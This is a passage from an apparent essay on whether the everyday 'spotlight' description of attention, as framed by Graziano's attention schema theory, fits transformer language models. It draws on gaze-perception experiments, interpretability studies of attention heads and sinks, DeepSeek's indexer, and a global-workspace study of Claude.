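Under AST, the schema also helps control attention, which the spotlight description doesn't obviously do. A gap in the schema should therefore make control worse. Graziano and colleagues cite an experiment by Tsushima, Sasaki and Watanabe in which a distractor drew more attention when people were unaware of it. In an experiment from Graziano's own laboratory, attention to a stimulus fluctuated more when people weren't aware of it. Graziano and colleagues admit that other explanations are possible. Still, knowing the word "spotlight" is unlikely to produce these moment-to-moment differences in how attention behaves.

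If most mammals and birds have an attention schema, as Graziano thinks, the schema can't depend on knowing about lamps. The spotlight description would then be one of the cultural elaborations people have added to the built-in model. It gives the model's diffuse picture of attention a sharp edge and puts someone in charge of it. Other elaborations need not involve light. The word "attend", for example, comes from a Latin verb for stretching towards something.

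### Seeing gaze as a beam

Graziano's group thinks people keep track of each other's attention partly by modelling it as a beam from the eyes. If so, people's model of attention includes a beam that doesn't exist and looks rather like a spotlight.

Guterstam, Kean and colleagues tested the idea in *Implicit model of other people's visual attention*. Participants saw pictures of a paper tube standing on a table, with a man's face in profile looking at it from one side. They tilted a line to show how far the tube could lean before it fell over. If people unconsciously treated the gaze as a gentle push, they should think the tube could lean further towards the face, where the push would help hold it up, than away from it.

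Among 147 people tested online, the average difference between the two directions was 0.64 degrees. A real force of about a hundredth of a newton, about as strong as a barely noticeable breeze, would have the same effect. When the man wore a blindfold, the difference was 0.15 degrees, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Nobody guessed the purpose of the experiment. In a larger survey, only about 5 per cent of people said that vision involves something leaving the eyes, and removing people who said this from the tilting experiment didn't change the main result.

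Three smaller laboratory experiments followed. The bias was 0.67 degrees when the head faced the tube, but it did not appear when the head faced away. It also disappeared when participants believed that the tube was made of concrete. In the experiment most relevant to attention, two groups of 15 people saw the same pictures. The group told that the man was looking at the tube showed a bias of 0.63 degrees, while the group told that he was looking past it at the wall showed a bias of 0.12 degrees.

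The statistician Andrew Gelman (2019), in *The issue of how to report the statistics*, objected that the researchers based their conclusion on a bias that differed significantly from zero in one condition but not in another, without testing whether the two conditions differed from each other. The blog Neuroskeptic had already raised the same objection, and Guterstam had replied there that the difference between conditions wasn't one of the team's hypotheses and that they couldn't calculate it consistently for all four experiments. Gelman quoted this reply and thought it missed the point, because a hypothesis should be about the underlying effect, not about which results reach significance.

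The two groups of 15 differ by 0.51 degrees, and the published figures imply a standard error of roughly 0.49, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. This is the only comparison that changes what the man is attending to while keeping the picture the same. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that people were responding to attention rather than the direction of a face.

The basic effect has held up better, though it may be smaller than it first appeared. Pan and Gage repeated the online task with more than 500 people in *What drives the magnitude of perceived forces emanating from eyes*, a student poster from the University of Michigan. They found the bias with open eyes and not with a blindfold, but it was only 0.24 degrees. Nobody seems to have published a failed replication.

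Guterstam's group has also looked for signs of the beam in how people perceive movement. After people watch something move in one direction, still or random patterns seem to drift the opposite way. In *A motion aftereffect from viewing other people's gaze*, Renet, Randall and Guterstam (2024) showed people a drawing of a face looking at a tree, followed by a field of moving dots. For the dots to look balanced between left and right, an extra 1.18 per cent of them had to move in the direction of the gaze. When the face looked away from the tree, the shift was −0.47 per cent. This time the researchers tested the difference between the two conditions directly and found it significant.

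Renet, Löfström and colleagues (2026), in *Motion aftereffects from viewing another's gaze*, then put the dots at five heights. They found a significant shift of 1.36 per cent on the line between the face and the tree and concluded that the effect is confined to a narrow region around that line. But the shift just above the line was 0.96 per cent, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. In both studies the researchers excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for doing too poorly on the dot task.

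Görner and colleagues suggested that the apparent movement may instead arise because people who see someone looking at an object expect that person to reach for it or walk towards it. Guterstam and Graziano, in *Encoding gaze as implied motion*, thought this unlikely because their pictures showed only a head, but they conceded that their evidence so far was correlational. They proposed testing whether adding faint movement to a display changed people's judgements of who was attending to what. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, hidden movement flowing from a face towards an object made people about 6 per cent more likely to judge that face the more attentive one, and movement in the reverse direction had no effect. This supports the view that the movement signal helps people keep track of attention.

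The experiments make it plausible that people's model of other people's attention includes a beam that doesn't exist, but they don't show that anyone models their own attention this way. Graziano and colleagues expect the two models to be related, but they think the model of one's own attention draws on richer information and also helps control attention. The beam's shape may also come from the eyes, which point at one place at a time. This could also explain why people who describe attention as a spotlight give it a single focus.

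### How spotlight talk is connected to human attention

If the spotlight description can be about human attention despite all this, neither the wrong number of foci nor the imaginary operator can by itself stop it from being about a transformer. Someone who wants to disqualify it has to argue that the mismatch is much worse in a transformer, or that the description is connected to people in some way that it isn't connected to a transformer.

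In humans, the spotlight description and attention influence each other. Posner's experiments depend on participants understanding an instruction to attend to one side. When they follow it, their reaction times change on that side, so a few words in the language of the spotlight have changed which signals the brain selects. Attention also influences how people describe it. A driver who says "sorry, I was focusing on the road" has usually missed part of the conversation because her attention was on the road. Her statement leaves out the competing neurons and may be wrong about there being one focus, but she would probably have said something different if her attention had been on the conversation.

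Children learn to use words such as "concentrate" while directing their own attention, and other people correct them when they plainly aren't concentrating. By the time they write about focusing on something, they have had years of practice matching the words to what their attention is doing, whereas a language model learns the words from the finished text. Not all spotlight talk reflects what the speaker's attention is doing. People say "you have my full attention" out of politeness, and some of the metaphor comes from lamps and eyes.

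## Where does the spotlight description fail for a transformer?

The spotlight description makes some errors about a transformer that would be normal simplifications in an attention schema, but it also describes something a transformer doesn't have.

*From Cognition to Computation* (Zhao, Xu and Gao, 2024) compares human attention with the transformer's. Both select some information over the rest, but human attention has a limited capacity and has to keep shifting from one thing to another, whereas a transformer can process all parts of its input in parallel. People can also direct their attention on purpose, and Zhao and colleagues find no cognitive states in the transformer that could do the same. Their comparison is fair in outline, but it treats transformer attention as one thing. Examining individual heads shows more exactly where each assumption of the spotlight model fails.

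### The number of foci

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers with 96 attention heads each, or 9,216 heads in total. Each head has its own attention weights at every token position, so a 1,000-token text produces about 9.2 million sets of weights.

Recent models have similar numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 61 layers of 128 heads each. Its 7,808 heads produce about 7.8 million sets of weights for 1,000 tokens, and about 7.8 billion for the million tokens it can read at once.

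These totals are only a rough guide to how many selections a model makes. Beckmann and Queloz note that a single head can do several jobs at once. But some current models have fewer layers with softmax weights. The model in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) has three linear-attention layers for each softmax layer. A linear-attention layer keeps a running summary of the text instead of computing a weight for each earlier token, so it has no comparable weights to count.

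DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has something closer to a shared focus. In about half of its layers, a unit called an indexer scores compressed entries of the earlier text, each standing for about four tokens. It keeps the 1,024 highest-scoring entries, and all 128 heads in the layer attend only to these and the most recent 128 tokens. With a million tokens of text, the indexer keeps only about 0.4 per cent of the entries. A text of 1,000 tokens has only about 250 entries, so the indexer keeps them all. But the indexer selects entries separately in each of about thirty layers, and the heads still weight the selected entries differently. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer model that also has an indexer.

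A transformer's many heads are a misleading reason to think the spotlight description fits it far worse than it fits a person, who may have only a few foci. Psychologists count human foci by testing how well people detect or track things. A count of heads is a count of mechanisms, and that count would be very high for people too if Desimone and Duncan are right. Graziano's schema represents the overall winner of the competition in the brain, and it is less clear that a transformer has such a winner.

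The theory allows a description with one focus to merge the heads' selections if some state in the network summarises them. Without such a state, the description adds a single focus that the network doesn't have.

### How heads divide up a task

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out what individual heads do in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They gave it unfinished text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model ranked the correct name above the other in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 examples.

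Researchers say that a head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that do most of the work, in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and add a signal that the name is a repeat.
2. At the final "to", other heads attend to the second "John" and use this signal to change the queries of heads in later layers, which then give less weight to "John".
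3. Also at the final "to", these later heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy the name towards the output.

So GPT-2 has no single focus at the final "to". Some heads attend to "John" and others to "Mary", and attending to "John" makes "John" less likely as the next word.

Two further heads, which Wang and colleagues call negative name movers, also attend to names at the final "to", but they lower the score of whichever name they attend to. One of them is in the same layer as a name mover, so the network raises and lowers the scores of names in parallel. The name movers are in later layers, which could be described as the spotlight moving from "John" to "Mary", but that description doesn't account for the negative name movers.

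Later research has changed parts of this account. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists one of the two negative heads as a copy-suppression head, a label from McDougall and colleagues. Such a head lowers the score of a word that appears in the text and that earlier layers have made likely. The task with the two names is one case of this general behavior.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether the 26 heads also explain GPT-2's mistakes. They replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages. The reduced network produced the same name as the full model in 99.5 per cent of the cases the full model got right, but in only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. In a follow-up test, restoring some of the missing heads at selected positions raised agreement on the mistakes from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent.

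The reduced network resembles Bob's broken arm schema, which is stuck on "down". The network agrees with GPT-2 most of the time because both usually give the correct name. A simple account of where a model's attention goes could pass the same kind of test and still fail on unusual cases.

It is also unclear how far the details apply to newer models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examined the same task in six models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In each, altering a small part of the network's activity reversed the answer. This suggests the models have something in common, but not that they divide the work among their heads as GPT-2 does.

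### Location

A person reading a page can attend to a word itself, but a head that attends to a token position takes information from the residual stream there, which may already contain information from other tokens. For example, a head in the third layer reads the streams after heads in the first two layers have added to them.

In GPT-2, some heads copy information about the first "John" to the position of the next word, "went". Later heads at the second "John" attend to "went", and the information they retrieve there shows that "John" has already appeared. Someone who looked only at the attention weights would think the verb mattered, when the useful information is about the name.

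In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an attention weight often covers a group of tokens rather than a single position. Some entries stand for about four tokens each, and about half of the layers use entries that stand for 128 tokens each. Only the most recent 128 tokens remain available individually.

This is a distortion because the spotlight description is right that something has been selected but can be wrong about what. In the GPT-2 example the information has moved by only one position, but in a long text a late position can hold information from the beginning.

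### Width

A head can give nearly all its weight to one token or spread it over many, so each head has something like a width. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) estimated the smallest number of tokens per head that kept a model's average prediction loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, within 5 per cent of normal. They ran nine models on 1,024-token stretches of text and let every head at every position keep only its highest weights, setting the rest to zero.

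On web text, the number was 12 for Gemma-2-9B, 16 for Llama-3-8B and 33 for Qwen-2.5-7B, but 226 for Gemma-7B. Keeping randomly chosen tokens instead made the models' predictions much worse.

The limit of twelve tokens out of 1,024 applies to each head at each position, and different heads can keep different tokens. Together, the heads of Gemma-2-9B may still use much of the text for one prediction, even if each head resembles a narrow beam. Mudarisov and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate doesn't pick out a single set of tokens that the model uses.

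The number also depends on the length of the text. The researchers tested three models on the same final 128 tokens while varying how much text came before. With 256 tokens of web text in total, Llama-3-8B needed 10 tokens per head, and with 2,048 it needed 57. As a share of the text, the number fell from 3.9 to 2.8 per cent.

Some of these numbers may be too high because setting weights to zero reduces a head's total weight, which can do damage even if the missing tokens were unimportant. When the researchers scaled up the remaining weights to sum to one again, the models often needed far fewer tokens.

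They also found that some heads and layers were much more sensitive to the cut than others. Describing attention as having one width therefore treats many widths as one, just as describing it as having one focus treats many selections as one.

### Movement

*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that when a transformer reads a prompt, it calculates the attention weights for all positions and heads in a layer in parallel. There is therefore no order in which a spotlight could visit the tokens within a layer.

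A transformer's layers run one after another, and it generates text one token at a time. A head's attention weights usually change from one generation step to the next, so it may attend mostly to one word and then mostly to another. But the head calculates each set of weights from the current queries and keys, and it doesn't have to pass through the words in between.

The spotlight description is right that a transformer's attention changes, but it distorts the change by implying that attention travels along a path. Human attention may also shift without travelling, so on this point the description doesn't clearly fit transformers worse than it fits people, at least while the transformer is generating text.

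### Someone who directs it

A transformer has no separate unit that controls where its heads attend. Each head calculates its attention weights from its matrices and the residual stream. Training fixes the matrices, but the network calculates new attention weights for every text. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the attention weights as learned during training and conclude that past learning alone determines where a transformer's attention goes. If a user asks for the dates in a document, the request becomes part of the text and can affect later queries. This is a little like how a person's goals influence which signals win the competition in the brain.

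Parts of a transformer can also control what other parts attend to. In GPT-2, the heads that attend to the second "John" steer the name mover heads away from that name. But these steering heads are the same kind of unit as the name movers, and their own input comes from earlier heads.

Someone separate from the process who directs it is therefore a false addition, as it is for people if Desimone and Duncan are right.

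### The supply of attention

The everyday phrase "paying attention" also implies that attention is in limited supply. This is true within a single head, where the weights sum to one, so a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others.

Mudarisov and colleagues saw this competition when they gave four models a question, a fact that answered it and more and more background text. As the background grew, the heads gave the fact less weight and ranked it lower. On average, the models also became less confident in the right answer. This resembles what happens when someone looks for one sentence in a longer and longer document.

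But the heads don't share a supply of attention weight. If one head gives 0.9 of its weight to "Mary", another at the same position can still give 0.9 of its own to "John". The spotlight description also distorts the computation by treating the limit within each head as a limit on the whole system.

In some newer models, even a single head's attention weights can add up to less than 1. DeepSeek-V4 adds a learned term to the total that each head divides its exponentials by. In the earlier example of "muddy river bank", the exponentials added up to 11.11, so an extra term of 100 would raise the total to 111.11. The weights would then be about 0.07 for "river", 0.02 for "muddy" and 0.01 for "bank", or 0.10 altogether, so the head would take very little from any of them.

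### Large weights with little effect

Whatever a spotlight falls on should have the most effect on what a person thinks and does next. But in a transformer, much of the attention weight often falls on the first token, which is usually a marker for the start of the text and has no meaning of its own. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in a 15-billion-parameter model, where the first token received 46.7 per cent of the attention weight on average and 83 per cent in one layer.

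The usual explanation is that standard softmax weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is useful to a head. Putting the leftover weight on a meaningless marker does little harm.

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head that attended mostly to the first token barely changed the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They then removed many such heads together. Pruning Gemma-3-4B by 12.5 per cent lowered its average score on eight tests only from 0.648 to 0.641, but pruning Llama-3.1-8B by 25 per cent lowered its average from 0.673 to 0.631 and its MMLU score from 0.653 to 0.524. So these heads contribute little individually, but removing many of them can still make a model noticeably worse.

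The first token also matters more than its lack of meaning suggests. Sok and colleagues cite evidence that models trained with the marker can perform much worse without it. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites research that treats the sink as a way for a head to do nothing, which limits how much the layers mix information, but it cites a more recent analysis arguing that the sink carries information that shapes the output.

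Giving heads another way to assign less than their full weight to the tokens doesn't entirely stop them from favoring the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that several heads still gave it a lot of weight after a learned sink was added. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) says that this can also happen in DeepSeek-V4, and that punctuation marks can act as local sinks.

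Attention means giving some signals more effect than others, so a large weight that has hardly any effect barely counts as attention. A schema that copied the raw weights would often represent the network as attending mostly to a blank marker, while a schema of attention itself could leave out most of the weight on that marker. The spotlight description also leaves it out, which seems harmless.

Sinks make covariation harder to test. Researchers can easily record attention weights, but they also need to find out which ones matter. As a simple correction, Mudarisov and colleagues ranked tokens by the weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. On web text, this reduced the number of tokens that Llama-2-7B needed from 85 to 60, but it made little difference for most of the other models. The correction also measures only what a head takes from a token, which later layers may not use.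 To measure the effect on the model's output, researchers have to change or remove the head's contribution, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Where the description fits

The spotlight description is partly right, because transformers do select, and a head's selection can be sharp. The name mover heads give "Mary" more than half of their attention weight on average, although the sentence has more than a dozen tokens.

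A transformer is also more like a spotlight when it generates text than when it processes a prompt. During generation, the system reuses the stored keys and values of earlier positions, so only the newest position needs new queries. GPT-3 therefore calculates 9,216 new sets of attention weights for each token it adds, not millions. The spotlight description correctly gives attention one starting point at a time, but it doesn't account for the thousands of separate selections that the model makes from that point, all drawing on the text so far.

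The table lists the description's five commitments, followed by the assumptions about supply and effect.

| The spotlight description | The transformer | Kind of inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention has one focus | Thousands of heads select in parallel | Merging if some state summarises the heads, otherwise false addition |
| The focus has a location | Weights fall on positions that may hold information from elsewhere | Distortion |
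| The focus has a width | Each head has its own spread of weights | Merging |
| The focus moves | Heads calculate new weights at each step, and nothing travels | Distortion |
| Someone separate directs it | Matrices and the residual stream determine the weights, and some heads influence others | False addition |
| Attention has a limited supply | Tokens compete within a head, but heads have no shared supply | Distortion |
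| What is in focus has the most effect | Some large weights have little effect | Omission of attention sinks |

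## Can many attention heads be summarised as a single focus?

The spotlight model would be a fair simplification of a transformer if its many attention heads together behaved like one focus. We can test this by replacing all the heads' attention weights with a single distribution over the text and seeing what is lost.

### Two heads and their average

The simplest summary is an average. Suppose a text has four tokens and two heads, A and B, attend to it from the last position:

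| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Head B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum, with B counting 20 times as much as A | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

The average is one distribution, but it has two peaks with a gap between them, so it has no single focus. Awh and Pashler took the same pattern as evidence against a single spotlight in people. The average also describes neither head, since each attends almost entirely to one token.

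The average can also misrepresent influence. If B affects the model's output twenty times as much as A, token 4 matters far more than token 1, although the average gives them equal weight. The last row of the table corrects for this and does have a single focus, but the attention weights alone aren't enough to calculate the correction.

If both heads had favoured token 1, the plain average would have been a good summary. So a summary can work if the heads mostly agree, or if the heads that disagree have little effect. But it supports the case for an attention schema only if some state in the network also carries it, since an average that only a researcher calculates does not affect the model.

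### How much heads agree

Engineers have measured agreement between heads because a model runs faster if its heads can share one selection of tokens. *ProxyAttn* (2025) took the 1,024 tokens that one head weighted most and measured how much of another head's weight fell on them. In long texts, the share was very high in every layer except the first. Attention sinks, which many heads share, probably account for some of this overlap.

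*Less Is More* (2025) found similar agreement in Qwen3-8B while it worked on a mathematics problem. The 4,000 or so tokens that each head weighted most overlapped substantially across all 32 heads in a layer. The text was at least 20,000 tokens long by then, so each head's set could include up to a fifth of it. Heads whose sets overlap may still give the most weight to different tokens.

Agreement is lower with a stricter cut-off. *Token Sparse Attention* (2026) looked at the top 1 per cent of tokens in each layer. Neighbouring layers shared a moderate fraction of them, but the overlap fell quickly with distance between layers. Heads within a layer also differed in which tokens they favoured.

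Heads differ even more in width. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) compared heads that retrieve information from earlier in a text of about 64,000 tokens. In one head, 21 tokens accounted for 90 per cent of the attention weight, while in another head of the same model it took 24,621. *ProxyAttn* likewise found that heads that ranked the tokens in a similar order differed mainly in how far down the ranking their attention extended.

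### A summary that many models share

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, computed a single summary over all of a model's heads, for 67 models and 850 documents. They start with the weight that a head gives a token and multiply it by the length of the vector that the head writes from that token. They average the result over every position in the document, add up the heads, and scale the total to one:

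$$a_s = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{h}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\omega_s^{(h)}A_{s,t}^{(h)}$$

Here A is the weight that head h gives to token s from position t, ω is the length of the vector, n is the number of tokens, and Z is the scaling factor. The result, called per-token marginal attention, measures how much attention each token receives from the model as a whole. If head B's large effect in the earlier example came from writing vectors twenty times as long, ω would correct for that difference in length.

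The models largely attended to the same tokens. Maiorca and colleagues compared each model's ranking of the tokens with the consensus of the others, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.87, but it fell to 0.02 when they used the consensus for a different document. They had already removed the average effect of a token's position in the text, so the similarity wasn't merely due to all the models attending more to the beginning. Punctuation didn't explain it either.

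Marginal attention also partly reflects each token's influence on the output. The researchers estimated how much a tiny change to each input token would alter the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model. Over 85 documents, the correlation between this influence and marginal attention averaged 0.635, or 0.534 without the correction for vector length. Some correlation is expected because, if the attention weights stay fixed, a head passes on a change to a token in proportion to the weight it gives that token. But marginal attention adds up the sizes of the heads' contributions, even though their effects can cancel. In four trained models, the researchers found only modest cancellation within layers. Cancellation can still matter for a particular word. For example, GPT-2's negative name mover heads make "Mary" less likely by attending to it.

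These results show that a useful summary exists, but not that it has a focus. A correlation between rankings doesn't measure how sharply attention concentrates on the top few tokens. The summary also averages over every position in the document, so it can't show attention moving, and a single moving focus could produce the same average as several fixed ones.

The attention profile that models share seems to depend mostly on which words matter in the text. Mamba and RWKV-4 are language models without attention heads, yet the influence of each input token on their output matches the profile about as well as a transformer's does. A state inside a transformer that varied with this profile might therefore be tracking the text and not the model's own attention. It would also vary with the attention of most other models given the same document, so covariation with the profile can't easily show which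 model's attention the state is about.

### Learning how much each head counts

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) wanted to know which parts of a text a model had used to write a given sentence. A common method is to average attention over all heads, but earlier work had found this accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others.

In their example, the model Phi-3.5-mini is given a report of an American football game and generates the statement that a player's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head in layer 19 attends to "27", "21" and "25", the distances of his three field goals. Two other heads attend to apparently unrelated parts of the report. The score averaged over all the heads is highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

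Their own method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head:

1. Take a text and the response that a model wrote to it, and remove a random half or so of the text's tokens.
2. Measure how much less likely the response becomes.
3. Repeat this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples.
4. Choose the coefficients so that the weighted sum of the heads' attention best predicts these effects.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged each method by removing the five parts of a text that it scored highest and measuring how much less likely the response became. They also checked how well the scores predicted the effect of random removals. AT2 consistently did better than the plain average. It did about as well as a method that needs many new removals for every response, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where the average did badly. Coefficients learned from general examples worked nearly as well as those learned for a specific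 task.

This is evidence against averaging the heads, but not against every way of summarising them as a single focus. AT2 also reduces all the heads to one list of scores, and the list is useful because AT2 can weight some heads more than others. In the two-head example, it could learn to give B twenty times A's coefficient. A fixed coefficient is plausible because Maiorca and colleagues found that, within a model, each head's share of the total varies very little between documents.

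Still, AT2's scores can have several peaks, and nothing in the network computes them. The researchers learned the coefficients by ablating parts of the input thousands of times, which the model can't do while answering a question.

### A summary inside the network

DeepSeek's indexers, the units that choose which earlier tokens the heads in a layer may attend to, do exist inside the network. An earlier design than the one in DeepSeek-V4 is simpler to analyse because it selects individual tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the indexer at position t gives each earlier token s this score:

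$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

The indexer has a few small heads, numbered j. Each one compares a query with a key, as an ordinary head does. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and the weight w sets how much each head contributes to a token's score. The indexer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and the main attention heads can attend only to those.

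DeepSeek first trained the indexer alone, with the rest of the model frozen. For each position, it added the attention weights across all the main heads in the layer and scaled the totals to sum to one. It then trained the indexer to reproduce this distribution by minimising the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. In a second stage, DeepSeek trained the whole model to work with the selected tokens. The indexer still learned only from how well it matched the main heads' attention, while the main model learned only from predicting text.

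For heads A and B, the target would be the average in the table, which is 0.46, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.46. An indexer that copied A alone would have an error of about 1.14, so training would move it towards two peaks. If it then kept two tokens, it would keep the first and the last. Head A would then put about 98 per cent of its weight on the first, and head B about 98 per cent on the last. The average is a poor description of each head, but it works well as a shortlist of tokens for both.

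An indexer's shortlist can work even when it is only roughly accurate. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a similar indexer and found that only about 56 to 66 per cent of the tokens it chose were among those that full attention weighted most. The chosen tokens still covered 95 to 98 per cent of the attention weight, because the tokens the indexer missed mostly had little weight.

DeepSeek presents the indexer as a way to save computation and doesn't compare it with an attention schema. The comparison is an inference from the design, but several of the indexer's features support it. The indexer is separate from the attention it was trained to match, and much simpler. It merges many heads into one distribution, updates at every token, and helps control where the heads attend. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* describes another company's indexer that also learns by matching the main heads, so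 the design isn't unique to DeepSeek.

The indexer falls short of Graziano's schema in other ways. It only ranks tokens, whereas his schema would also represent things such as whether something outside attracted the attention. Each layer has its own indexer, as *IndexCache* (2026) explains, so the model has many summaries and nothing that combines them. The rest of the network doesn't receive the scores, which affect later processing only by determining which tokens the heads can use. A model asked what it is attending to therefore can't get the answer from its indexers.

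The spotlight description that the model learned from text plays no part in the indexer, which DeepSeek's engineers built and trained on attention weights. The indexer would do the same job in a model whose training text never contained the word "focus". Even if the indexer counts as a simple schema, the spotlight description would have to be connected to it in some way to count as one too.

### A focus on concepts

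In a brain, Graziano's schema represents the overall winner of the competition for attention. A transformer may have something like this winner, but it would be a concept rather than a place in the text.

Global workspace theory holds that most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace of limited capacity that many other processes can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, have a workspace that does a similar job. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

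Researchers first found, for every word in the model's vocabulary, the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later, on average over a thousand texts. The directions that are strongly active at a position show which concepts the model could put into words there. In one test, Claude was told to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. The direction for "orange" was the most active at several layers, although the word wasn't in the sentence.

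The directions account for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance in Claude's representation of a typical concept, but they have a disproportionately large effect on what Claude reports. When the researchers swapped this part of the representation for the corresponding part of another concept, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest of the representation did this in only 5 per cent.

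The workspace holds few unrelated things at once. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 word directions are active, but many of them belong to the same idea. In a test to count ideas, Claude read lists of 80 words. With unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 soon became active, including animals that Claude hadn't reached yet. Claude seemed to represent the category rather than remember the individual animals. When a list switched from animals to colours, colour words took over after the first colour.

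Other results resemble a single focus. In one experiment, researchers mixed the starting vectors of two country names in varying proportions. Early layers reflected the proportions, but from just over a third of the way through the network, the representation was nearly always close to one country or the other. Claude could hold two concepts at the same position when told to, but it had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while thinking about something else.

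The spotlight description fits the workspace much better than it fits the attention heads. The workspace has roughly one focus per layer, which can be a narrow concept or a broad category, and instructions can change it. But the focus falls on a concept rather than a position in the text, and one concept replaces another without anything travelling between them. A statement such as "I'm focusing on the animals" could be a reasonable summary of the workspace without accurately describing individual heads.

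But the workspace is only part of the network, and its directions never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity. When the researchers suppressed the most active directions, Claude could still classify text, answer multiple-choice questions and predict the next word in most ordinary writing, but it did much worse at summarising, translating and reasoning in several steps. So much of the selection happens outside the workspace, and a spotlight model that covered only the workspace would leave it out. The method also finds only concepts with single-word names, so the count of six may be too low.

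The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, discussed the work with one of its authors while it was in progress. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they point out that 25 concepts is many more than the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory. They suggest that the concepts may be facets of a single "state of mind", and see the later experiments with lists as support for this. They also think the experiment with mixed country names provides some evidence of the all-or-nothing entry that the theory predicts, which they had found missing from an earlier draft. They remain unsure whether the workspace's limits resemble those of the human one.

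Dehaene and Naccache distinguish two properties that a conscious machine would need: making selected information available throughout the system, and monitoring itself. They connect self-monitoring with Graziano's model of attention. But nearly all the evidence for a single focus concerns the first property. When "orange" is active in the workspace, Claude has selected the concept of an orange, but an attention schema would have to represent the process of selecting it.

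There are some hints of this. While Claude concentrated on citrus fruits, words such as "thinking" and "focused" were also active in some layers, though they may only reflect the instruction to concentrate. In another test, the researchers told Claude not to think about something, and words such as "damn" and "fail" became active on more than 80 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent or fewer before Claude was trained to act as an assistant. The model may be detecting its own lapses of attention, but Gurnee and colleagues are cautious about that reading because they haven't shown that an actual lapse, and not just the instruction, causes the words to appear.

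### Testing a coarse description

Causal abstraction is a more formal way to check whether a simple description fits a complicated network. As *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) explains, you write the description as a small algorithm and choose a mapping from states of the network to states of the algorithm. The description holds if a change to the algorithm and the corresponding change to the network have matching results.

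For the spotlight, the algorithm could have a single variable, "focus", which determines what the model says next. A common test goes like this:

1. Run the network on two texts in which the focus should be different.
2. Take the part of the network's state that supposedly represents the focus in the second text, and copy it into the run on the first.
3. Check whether the output is what the algorithm predicts for the first text with the second text's focus.

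The proportion of matches is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

The average of heads A and B fails a simple version of this test. If the two heads exchange their attention weights, so that A attends to token 4 and B to token 1, the average stays the same. But if B has twenty times A's effect, the exchange raises token 1's share of the influence from 0.06 to 0.86. An algorithm could predict this change correctly from the weighted sum, but not from the average alone.

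The single-focus summary comes closer to holding in models that read images as well as text. *Gaze Heads* (2026) identified heads that attend to whichever part of an image a model is describing. Forcing the top 100 of these heads to attend to a different region made the model describe that region instead. For this task, "the model is looking at the left panel" is a good coarse description, since redirecting the heads changes the output in the expected way. The effect appeared in several kinds of model, but not in those whose image-processing part stayed frozen during training.

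This focus covers only one step of the task. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) examined a model with 1,152 heads and identified separate groups of heads that read the next panel of a comic strip, link pieces of information together, pass them on, and determine the language of the answer. The top 100 gaze heads included 23 of the 32 heads that did the reading, but none of the 16 that determined the language. Tracking only where the gaze heads attended would therefore show which panel the model was describing, but not how the language was determined.

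Sutter and colleagues show that causal abstraction can also be far too easy to satisfy. They prove that if the mapping can be as complicated as you like, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm can be mapped perfectly onto any neural network. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal states. A flexible enough mapping can then identify the input from the state and supply whatever value the algorithm needs, so the mapping performs the computation that the network was supposed to perform.

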